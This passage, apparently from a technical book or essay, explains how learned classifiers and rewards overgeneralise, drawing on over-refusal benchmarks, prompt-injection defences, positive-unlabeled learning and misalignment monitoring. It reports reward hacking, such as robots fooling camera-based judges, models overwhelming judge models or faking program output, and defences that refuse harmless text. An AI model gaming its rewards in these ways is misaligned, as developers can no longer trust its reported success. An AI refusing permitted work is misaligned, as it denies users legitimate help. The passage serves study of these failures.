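Good behaviour can also spread too far. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse safe ones that contain the same words. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built an early test for this, called XSTest. It has 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and a set of unsafe questions for comparison.

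Dangerous requests are rare, so most of a model's refusals can be wrong even if it refuses only a small share of safe requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model refuses all of those and 1% of the safe ones, only about 9% of the requests it refuses are dangerous.

Defences against prompt injection have produced far higher rates. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Some defences fine-tune the model on attacks and harmless text to teach it not to obey the attacks. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless pieces of technical writing containing phrases like "override timeout settings". The table shows how many the models refused to process.

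| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 70.5% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 54.5% | 36.1% |

These defences were trained on harmless text as well as attacks, so they did not learn from positive examples alone. Li and Zhao think the models still learned to react to certain words, because those words were common in the attacks and rare in the harmless examples. The agency's random sample of phone users had the same weakness, because it included few journalists. Harmless texts that contain the suspicious words would be near-miss negatives, and a rule based on the words alone would misclassify them during training.

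The fault does not seem inherent in this kind of training. When Li and Zhao tested Llama-3.1-8B with a newer defence, Meta SecAlign, the model refused only 0.2% of harmless texts, compared with 0.6% without it. Those figures must come from a larger set of texts, since one refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%, so the comparison with the older defences is only approximate.

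## What happens when a system pursues a goal learned from examples of success?

An email filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will keep doing so as long as people send the same kinds of messages, because the filter doesn't affect what arrives. A classifier's error rate can rise, however, when a developer uses the classifier to reward an agent, a system that chooses actions and learns from their results. This training, called reinforcement learning, makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. If the classifier accepts something it should reject, the agent is rewarded for producing it and learns to produce more.

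### One false success in 10,000

Suppose a developer wants a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, and a classifier judges success from a camera image. When the arm moves at random, it ends up in one of 10,000 equally likely states. The cup is on the shelf in 100 of these states, and the classifier accepts all 100. It also accepts one other state, in which the arm holds the cup near the camera so that the cup appears to be on the shelf.

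This classifier is excellent at sorting random states, with 100% recall, a false-positive rate of about 0.01% and 99% precision. A test on 1,000 random states would miss its only error nine times out of ten.

Now the developer gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching an accepted state and deducts 0.01 for every second it takes. Putting the cup on the shelf takes 20 seconds and earns 0.80. Holding it up to the camera takes 5 seconds and earns 0.95. A robot that maximises its reward will hold up the cup every time, so the unchanged classifier has zero precision on the states the robot produces. The robot only has to come across the false success during training. If it tries states at random, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 attempts and a more than 99% chance within 50,000.

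In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that falls far short of the best one, because training changes which states occur. They also show that a low enough error does guarantee a good policy, but that no fixed level of error is low enough in every situation. Similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for straying from its original behaviour.

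### Rewards learned from demonstrations

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) showed on three simulated tasks that two common ways of learning a reward from examples fail in opposite directions. The tasks were making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object, and stacking a red cube on a blue one.

A system can learn its goal from a network trained on recorded states whose true reward is known, which then predicts the reward everywhere else. The positive examples here are the states where the network's predictions are reliable. Nothing marked the unreliable ones, so the network predicted high rewards in unfamiliar states, and the agents exploited this. A walker struck a walking pose and stood still. A lifting arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and a stacking arm hid all the objects from the camera. Taking the lowest prediction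 from several networks helped the walker at first, but its performance soon deteriorated because none of the networks was reliable in the unfamiliar states.

The other way is to train a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, counting everything the agent does as failure. This works while the agent is incompetent. Once the agent begins to succeed, its successes are labelled as failures, and the classifier can separate them from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details such as lighting. In the lifting task, the classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it was trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of those that Xu and Denil had held back from training. Its boundary had shrunk around the training examples, so the agent received almost no reward to learn from.

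Xu and Denil instead treated the agent's behaviour as unlabeled and trained the classifier with the non-negative formula of Kiryo and colleagues. In the first setting, the agent got no reward in states that the classifier marked as unlike those with known rewards. On the lifting task, agents trained this way did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

The method needs a class prior, here the share of the agent's behaviour that counts as success. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The classifier tended to reject everything at lower values and accept everything at higher ones. But the true share changes as the agent learns. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time early in training and 90% later, a fixed prior of 0.5 is far too high at first and too low later. Xu and Denil chose the value by trial and left a better method to future work.

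Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the idea to stored robot recordings. They trained a network to assign each state s a reward R(s) between 0 and 1, using the unbiased PU formula, π·P⁺ + (U⁻ − π·P⁻), with logarithmic penalties. The demonstrations were the positive examples, and the other recordings were the unlabeled ones. The best R(s) is π times the ratio of how common the state is in the demonstrations to how common it is in the unlabeled recordings, up to a maximum of 1. A state equally common in both therefore gets a reward of π. They set π to 0.5 for every task for convenience, without estimating it.

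The method still worked well. On a block-sliding task, the robot scored 214, compared with 312 for a robot trained on the true rewards. It scored 58 when every demonstration got a reward of 1 and every other recording got 0, the tightest possible boundary. Training on fixed recordings also makes exploitation harder, because the robot learns by imitating the better recorded actions and has little chance to discover a false success that the recordings lack. Later work such as *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the non-negative version of the formula.

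### Opening the wrong drawer

Success detectors are now much better, at least on fixed test sets. The one in *GroundedDream* (2026) correctly judged 468 of 500 robot recordings, though it mistook 24 of the 224 failures for successes. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a robot trains on such a detector's scores.

Researchers told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. At first, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and instead pulled the upper one further open in 14.1%. The researchers then trained copies of it on three different rewards. Two came from Robometer and RoboReward-8B, networks that score a video of a robot against its instruction. The third came from the simulator, which registers whether the middle drawer is open. The table shows how the two rates changed, in percentage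 points.

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement under all three. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. *Robometer* (2026) had reported a related fault in its competitor, RoboReward, which it said often gave full marks when a robot handled an object other than the bowl it was supposed to move.

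In the cup example, the false success scored higher than the true one. Luo and colleagues show that a false success can become more common even without scoring higher. Their analysis assumes that training raises the average score while penalising departures from the original policy. The best policy then multiplies each possible attempt's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. When the penalty is strong, any kind of outcome that scores above the average becomes more common.

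Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt got exactly the average score for its kind and β were 0.5, attempts that achieved little would become less common, while successes would rise from 17% to 30% of all attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what the training did.

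The problem was hard to see in the standard accuracy measure. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer ranked the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The overall accuracy was high because most failures were easy to recognise, just as most of the NSA's random phones were easy to tell from a courier's.

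Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube beside it. The robot chose cubes by position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and decoy stacks could become more common only if they scored higher than target stacks. Before any training, the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would become more common in one of three arrangements. Training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

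A detector can also become less sensitive to failures when nobody trains against it. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, taught a simulated robot to put a cube in a tray, using only successes that the simulator had confirmed. A vision-language model judged the attempts but had no effect on the training. Training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. But among failures in which the arm was still holding the cube over the tray, the share that the model accepted as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. After training, more of these cubes hovered below the tray's rim, which hid the gap beneath them from the camera. Undetected errors of this kind still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, because the robot failed much less often.

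When developers use automatic detectors to build training sets, the detectors' errors can become label noise. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how a failure mislabeled as a success enters the next robot's training data as a positive example.

### Which mistakes do the damage?

Language models that solve mathematics or coding problems also train on rewards from automatic checkers, and researchers can plant an error in a checker and observe its effect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that a model could learn to trigger did lasting harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker. It stalled at 64.3% when the checker also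 accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the accepted word was "python".

The results differed because of what came with the word. Models that learned to say "Certainly" still did the sum, while those that learned to say "python" wrote out a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depends on how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start and on whether it usually accompanies right or wrong answers. A rare behaviour that accompanies wrong answers tends to die out before it can spread.

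How far a checker's boundary spreads beyond the correct answer is a poor guide to the results. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range but made the results worse, apparently because it pushed the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

A checker that is more accurate on a fixed test is not necessarily safe to train against either. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to check mathematical answers. The fine-tuned checker was more accurate than the original on recorded answers, but a model trained against it learned to fool it and reached a lower peak score, 55.6 instead of 57.3. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language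 model judging it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model padded its answers with extra citations when the checker tested only whether the cited reasons were sufficient. That checker has the same weakness as a learner with only positive examples, because it can penalise missing reasons but not superfluous ones.

A model trained on a flawed reward does not always learn to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained coding models on a widely used set of tests that accept some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Yet on new problems these models scored only 0.20 points below others trained with stricter tests, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow. The models had made the same mistakes before training, and nothing suggested that they had learned to exploit the tests. But they had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights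 and trained for only 400 steps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weak judge improved on a medical test until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When trained against a stronger judge, it kept improving.

### A boundary that is both simple and tight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed changing the boundary of the learned concept itself. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits but also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as tight as possible but cannot identify new members. A conservative concept lies between the two, such as "odd numbers from 3 to 19" or, tighter still, "primes from 3 to 19".

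His main example is a powerful AI that has to make a burrito. The developer shows it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them may not exclude poison, since none of the ten objects was poisonous. The developer could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might then learn to avoid botulinum and still use ricin, or radioactive iodine if the developer adds ricin too. Each negative example rules out only the rules that accept it, so the developer would have to think of every danger in advance. A tight boundary around the five good burritos could exclude all of these poisons at once, because the good burritos contain none of them.

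A commenter asked whether this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the developer doesn't know about. If the data contain no poisoned burritos, a rule that accepts them is never penalized for it in training, however large the penalty.

The boundary also has to enclose the right kind of thing. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical, so a tight boundary around images of burritos would include both. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to draw the boundary around the objects that caused the images.

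*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an AI that learns to make screwdrivers from examples of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The AI should make an ordinary screwdriver, not a minuscule one that is cheaper to make. Ordinary classifiers are unreliable here because their negative examples are typical of objects people come across, and an AI searching for the highest score may produce objects nobody has seen. Training a second network to reject anything distinguishable from the original screwdrivers could be too strict, because the AI might be unable to match the exact shade of paint, for instance.

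Taylor and colleagues suggested that a conservative concept could be defined as the set of cases that are "unambiguously positive" given the training data. This set resembles the closure, so it also depends on which hypotheses the AI considers. They were unsure whether "conservative concept" names a single well-defined idea. Yudkowsky added that a tight concept may still contain a few dangerous cases, and that a powerful enough search could find them.

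### A burrito that someone can test

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the burrito example conflates two situations. In the first, the developer has only examples and hopes that the AI will extend the concept as intended. Christiano (2016) felt "hopeless" about that. In the second, the developer has a process that can test any candidate burrito, and defines a burrito as whatever this process would accept, given enough time. The process then supplies the reward. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an agent can earn a high reward by learning it and making only definite burritos, so the developer would not need to build in any conservatism.

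Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much easier than defining an ideal test, which would have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming that the AI could not tamper with the testing machine or fool it by using a poison the machine's builders didn't know about.

Christiano thought the difficulty depended on how much more capable the judge must be than the burrito maker. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought a modest advantage would probably be enough. He also thought developers could provide that advantage with limited extra computation, because the judge need not test every burrito. If it tests 1% of them, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the maker did, and total computation rises by only half. He said the biggest open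 problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

Later experiments support parts of both positions. When the simulator's record supplied the reward, Luo and colleagues' robot learned to open the right drawer without any conservative boundary, as Christiano's argument predicts. When a learned judge supplied the reward, the judge's errors shaped what the robot did, as Yudkowsky feared. Egashira and colleagues also tried using a correct checker for some training steps and a faulty one for the rest. Using the correct checker for one step in ten mostly made up for the milder faults, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two. Christiano's scheme would be less vulnerable to such faults, because no faulty checker would supply rewards between the tests.

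Occasional testing works better for training than for catching rare disasters. If an AI poisons one burrito in 10,000 and the judge tests a random 1% of burritos, 99% of the poisoned ones go untested.

### What does a tight boundary cost?

An agent needs only one good way to succeed, so its classifier can reject many true successes without making the agent do worse. Suppose the developer of the cup-carrying robot tightens the classifier until it rejects the false success and 50 of the 100 true ones. Recall falls by half, but the robot can still put the cup in one of the other 50 places and earn 0.80. It does worse only if the rejected half includes a better place, such as one it could reach in 10 seconds.

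Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme version in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, nearly all correct answers were in English, and learning was slow to start. One model then switched to Chinese and kept improving, while the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Egashira and colleagues note that a model would have nothing to learn from in any area of the subject where the checker rejected every answer.

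Strictness also fails when good solutions share a feature with bad ones. Luo and colleagues tried withholding reward if the robot moved any drawer other than the one named, but this did not work because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

A boundary around known solutions is likely to exclude more good ones as a system improves. Huang and colleagues tested hand-written rules that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and a larger share of those from stronger models. Those models could solve harder problems, whose answers were more likely to take a form the rules did not cover. Adding a learned checker to reconsider the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score from 55.0 to 57.3.

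Yudkowsky illustrated the same drawback with an AI that learns to move a box across a room by watching players who walk. If the AI plans conservatively, it will walk even when it can fly. He suggested that when an unusual step seems much better, the AI could ask the user about it instead of ruling it out.

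## How can developers detect the spread?

Positive examples that a developer holds back from training measure only recall, and only if the known positives are typical of all members, which tests of SCAR can only partly check. Unlabeled examples add the share A of the population that the classifier accepts. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give a short formula that connects these numbers to precision:

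precision = πr / A

The only unknown is the class prior π, the proportion of people who are couriers. In the three countries with identical phone records, the rule that accepts all 3,000 people who travel and phone like couriers has a precision of 100%, 33% or 7%, depending on how many of the 3,000 are couriers.

Without irreducibility, the data give only an upper limit on precision. For this rule the limit is 100%, which rules out no possible value. The list of 100 known couriers gives a lower limit of 3.3%.

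If a defector reveals that there are 1,000 couriers, developers can estimate the rule's precision with little uncertainty. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows how to turn a confidence interval for recall into limits on the false-positive rate at any cut-off. If the rule accepts all 20 held-back couriers, its recall is at least 86% with 95% confidence, so between 860 and 1,000 of the accepted people are couriers, and precision is between 29% and 33%.

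Developers often count every unlabeled case as a negative during testing. Claesen and colleagues point out that this can favour the wrong classifier. A rule that picked out exactly the 1,000 couriers would appear to make 900 mistakes, because only 100 of them are on the list, while a rule that accepted nobody would appear to make only 100 mistakes.

Treating unlabeled cases as non-members also makes good classifiers look mediocre when members are common. A standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that a classifier scores a random member higher than a random non-member. If members make up 40% of the population and a classifier has an AUC of 0.75 against unlabeled cases, Jain and colleagues' correction gives a true AUC of (0.75 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 0.92.

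They also provide a correction for lists that contain mistakes, which requires knowing the share of mistakes and assumes that the mistakes are typical non-members. Suppose a tenth of the agency's list consists of random non-couriers, and the rule accepts 88% of the list. Its recall among real couriers is then about 98%. If the mistakes are journalists instead, the rule accepts the whole list, and the same formula gives a recall of 111%. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the developer can at least tell that the assumption is wrong.

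### Choosing a classifier without negatives

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier and keep the best, so they need a way to compare them. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers on positive-unlabeled (PU) learning had used labeled negatives for this comparison. Developers who need PU learning have no labeled negatives, and if they had some, they could train on them. The study also tested 17 methods under common conditions, and it appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

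It compared the usual practice with two measures that need only positive and unlabeled cases. Proxy accuracy is a rearrangement of du Plessis and colleagues' error formula, so with enough data it ranks classifiers correctly, but the developer must know or estimate π. Proxy AUC counts unlabeled cases as negatives. This lowers the AUC of any classifier that is better than chance but keeps the classifiers in the same order, so the developer can compare them without knowing π.

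The table shows the accuracy of five methods on one task built from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The columns differ only in how the researchers chose each method's settings.

| Method | Chosen with true labels | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUbN | 87.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| VPU | 85.8% | 84.9% | 65.7% |
| LBE | 85.0% | 82.7% | 73.6% |
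| nnPU (the non-negative formula) | 82.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Holistic-PU | 81.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% |

Most of the 17 methods lost no more than about three points under proxy accuracy, but Holistic-PU fell to the level of guessing. Its other results match those of a classifier that accepts nearly everything. Proxy AUC was riskier because it measures how a classifier ranks cases and ignores the cut-off. On ImageNette, another collection of photographs, the version of VPU with the best proxy AUC ranked cases fairly well but accepted almost none of them.

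The way researchers drew the data in earlier comparisons had also put some methods at a disadvantage. Many formulas, including the unbiased and non-negative ones, assume that the unlabeled cases are a fresh sample of the whole population. In most experiments, however, researchers drew one sample, labeled some of its members and removed those from the unlabeled pool. If half of 10,000 cases are members and half of those get labels, only 2,500 of the remaining 7,500 cases are members, which is a third rather than the half that the formulas assume. This error grows as researchers label more positives, and the affected methods did worse with more labeled data.

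The remedy is to put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled pool when calculating the penalty. On the CIFAR-10 task in the table, with settings chosen by proxy accuracy, this raised the unbiased formula's score from 80.2% to 85.9% and the non-negative formula's from 82.0% to 85.5%. The change usually helped, though one method, Dist-PU, did slightly worse with it on two of the four photograph tasks.

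No method performed best in every test, and some of the oldest methods did well. The data sets were small, and about half the cases in the photograph tasks were members of the concept being learned, so the rankings may not hold for a concept as rare as couriers.

### What a few labels buy

A developer who can check even a small number of accepted cases learns something that no amount of unlabeled data can supply. Suppose the agency investigates 100 people drawn at random from the 3,000 its rule accepts, and finds that 33 are couriers. The 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n cases is about

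1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 9 percentage points here. Precision is therefore between 24% and 42%. If recall is complete, the country has between about 710 and 1,270 couriers, so the audit also provides the missing estimate of π. Halving the margin would take 400 checks.

If a developer checks n randomly chosen accepted cases and finds no errors, the error rate among accepted cases is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if a share e of the accepted cases are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. Showing that precision is at least 99% therefore takes about 300 checks without an error. If the checks find one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n.

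Random members of the population are a much worse choice for these checks, as they were for the NSA. A random sample of 1,000 phone users has a 14% chance of including no journalists. Even if the rule classified everyone in the sample correctly, the agency could conclude only that the boundary's spread covers less than 0.3% of the population, or 3,000 people. The rule accepts 3,000 people in total, so it could still be wrong about nearly all of them.

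Checking only the people the classifier accepts will not reveal the members it misses, so the developer also needs known positives held back from training or a sample of rejected cases. The investigators need better evidence than the classifier had. If they mistook one journalist in ten for a courier, they would measure a precision of about 40% when the true figure was 33%.

### A test set of look-alikes

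A developer can also collect difficult cases before putting a classifier to use. A simple way is to find the unlabeled cases whose features are most similar to those of each held-back positive, and have someone check whether they belong. For the couriers, about two of every three people found this way would be journalists.

People who know the subject can often name groups that resemble the positives, such as journalists, lorry drivers or aid workers. If hardly anyone in a group belongs to the target concept, developers don't have to investigate its members one by one. If the agency ran its rule on the 2,000 people in the register of press cards, the rule would accept all of them. Hardly any of them belong to the target concept, so at most about 1,000 of the rule's 3,000 acceptances can be correct.

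Each group needs its own result, because an overall average can hide a small group's result. If 60 of the 3,000 accepted people were war correspondents, a random audit of 100 would include none of them 13% of the time. However, this approach tests only the groups somebody thought of.

A third way to find neighbours is to change one feature of a known case. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test cases slightly so that the correct answer changed. For instance, they replaced a few phrases in one film review so that the film connected with its audience instead of failing to. Ordinary test sets come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same gaps and miss such cases. In a well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where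 one sentence implies the other. A model that relies on this coincidence will also do well on test pairs from the collection.

Gardner and colleagues built these contrast sets for ten language data sets, and models' performance fell by up to 25%. Producing 1,000 cases took one person about a week of work. They propose a stricter measure, under which a model passes only if it gets every case in a set of neighbours right. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each case right would pass only 66% of four-case sets. Failing a set shows that the model's boundary is wrong near that case, but a model can pass and still have the boundary wrong there, because nobody can write out every neighbour. Gardner and colleagues advise experts to write the cases without looking at a model's answers, because looking would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

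The same idea works for a language model's behaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to format answers as Python text, they exposed misalignment that had hardly appeared in answers to the plain questions.

### Where models disagree

A developer who cannot guess which cases are ambiguous may be able to find them by training several models that fit the same examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method for training such models, called DivDis. Suppose all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier can then fit the labels by recognising either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training photographs correctly, but the heads' answers on a separate set of unlabeled photographs must be as close as possible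 to statistically independent.

Training the heads to make independent predictions works better than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another on the unlabeled photographs would disagree completely while using the same features. The developer then labels a few of the cases on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. One labeled photograph of a cow in a desert might be enough to choose between the heads.

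The main test was to tell waterbirds from landbirds after training on photographs in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently in the ordinary way. Using the same kind of extra labels to pick the better of two such networks gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from making the heads differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128.

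DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity photographs, where its accuracy was 55.0% on the group it classified least accurately. On the same measure, a rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers could tune it using group labels and 40.6% when they could not.

All these experiments used labeled examples of both classes. With only positive examples, a head could fit the data by accepting everything. DivDis has an optional setting that keeps each head's share of "yes" answers near a chosen value, but for couriers, choosing that value would require another guess at π.

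Looking for people on whom two models disagree could still save the agency a lot of work. If one model used only travel and calls and another also used the register of press cards, they would classify the 2,000 journalists differently. Checking five of those journalists would give the agency good evidence about which model to keep. If it checked phone users at random instead, it would need about 2,500 checks to find five journalists.

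Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Ordinary networks tend to learn the same simple features, so several can make the same mistake. Given only travel and call records, all of them may accept the journalists. Agreement also depends on the unlabeled cases. If every unlabeled waterbird is also over water, a model that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds will give the same answers. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the choice of unlabeled data, and that adding more models does not solve the problem in practice.

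*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that models trained separately on artificial tasks, such as checking whether brackets match, sometimes learned different rules. A model's attention patterns govern how it combines the parts of its input, and the patterns on familiar inputs indicated which rule the model would follow on unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting spread from inside a language model

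Testing a language model for every behaviour that might have spread takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to predict the spread from the model's internal activity. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. They recorded the internal activity of four models on responses that supported or opposed each value, and calculated how similar these patterns were for each pair of values. They then trained the models on one value at a time and measured how each training run changed the model's adherence to the other values.

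The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. The best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so developers can learn almost nothing from the wording of two values about whether training on one affects the other. No measure of similarity could have scored above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and spread is not always.

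A trial run may be a better guide to the spread. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of a trait and compared several ways of predicting how the other traits would change.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with the actual change |
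|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 from a description of the experiment | up to 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts about itself | 0.23 |

The two studies measured different traits in different ways, so 0.45 and 0.71 are not directly comparable. Some of the changes would have been hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues conclude that this kind of spread remains hard to predict.

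Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the effect of training data without training. They used data that looked harmless but were known to shift a model's preferences. They averaged the model's internal activity over the data, added the average to its activity while it answered test questions, and counted the answers that showed an unwanted preference. For Qwen3-14B, the method took about a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

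| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. A developer who did not yet know the outcome could not tell which strength would produce it.

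Detecting a change while it happens seems easier than forecasting it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest using internal features such as the "toxic persona" as an early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, built for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every ten training steps, it measures how far the model's internal activity has moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. It uses these measurements to estimate the share of misaligned answers and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

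Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three data sets they had not used to build it. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before or at the same time as the misbehaviour. But almost half of the checkpoints (217) were dangerous. If only one in 100 were, the same error rates would make two of every three alarms false, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to run a fuller behavioural test. Harmless training can also move a model far along these directions, and the monitor may need recalibrating for a new model or training method.

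A trained model's internal activity can also help identify individual inputs on which it is likely to fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two limits. They located the part of the model's activity that encodes the comparison. They then gave the model an unfamiliar version, with prices in lira instead of dollars, copied that part of its activity into familiar questions, and checked whether it produced the same answer. If it did, the model was probably still using the method that had worked before. This check was better than earlier techniques at predicting whether the model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly, improving average AUC by 13.84%. However, it works only for tasks where someone has already identified how the model reaches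 its answers.

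## How can developers limit the spread?

A developer who finds cases that a classifier wrongly accepts can label some of them as negatives and train it again. A few well-chosen negatives can limit the spread more than thousands of random ones, because a random negative usually differs from the positives in many ways and so doesn't show which difference matters.

### One difference at a time

*Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970) described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. An arch was a block resting on two upright blocks with a gap between them. The program began with a description of one arch. According to *A Blocks World Learning Example*, it then broadened the description to include other arches and narrowed it to exclude near misses, structures that just fail to be arches. For example, if the two uprights touch, the structure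 is not an arch, so the program could add the condition that they must stand apart.

The teacher had to choose near misses that differed from the program's current description in only one respect. If a near miss differed in two, the program could not determine which difference disqualified the structure.

A negative example rules out more when it differs from the positives in only one respect. Suppose seeds have germinated at 12 to 19 degrees in damp soil, and the botanist assumes that germination requires both temperature and moisture to lie within some range. If seeds then fail at 25 degrees in equally damp soil, the heat must be to blame, and the botanist can rule out every temperature from 25 upwards in any soil. If they fail at 25 degrees in very dry soil, the cause could be heat or drought, so the botanist can rule out only conditions that are at least as hot and at least as dry. With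 ten measurements, a negative that is higher than every positive on all ten rules out only cases that are at least as high on all ten.

For the agency, a near-miss negative would be a journalist with a press card whose travel and phone records look like a courier's but who is known not to be one. If the agency has the register of press cards, and its learner assumes a range for each feature, one such example is enough to exclude all 2,000 journalists. Without the register, the learner can't distinguish that person from a courier, so the example doesn't help. With a neural network, one example isn't guaranteed to be enough even with the register, because training reduces an average penalty, and one negative among thousands barely changes that average.

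### Twins and look-alikes

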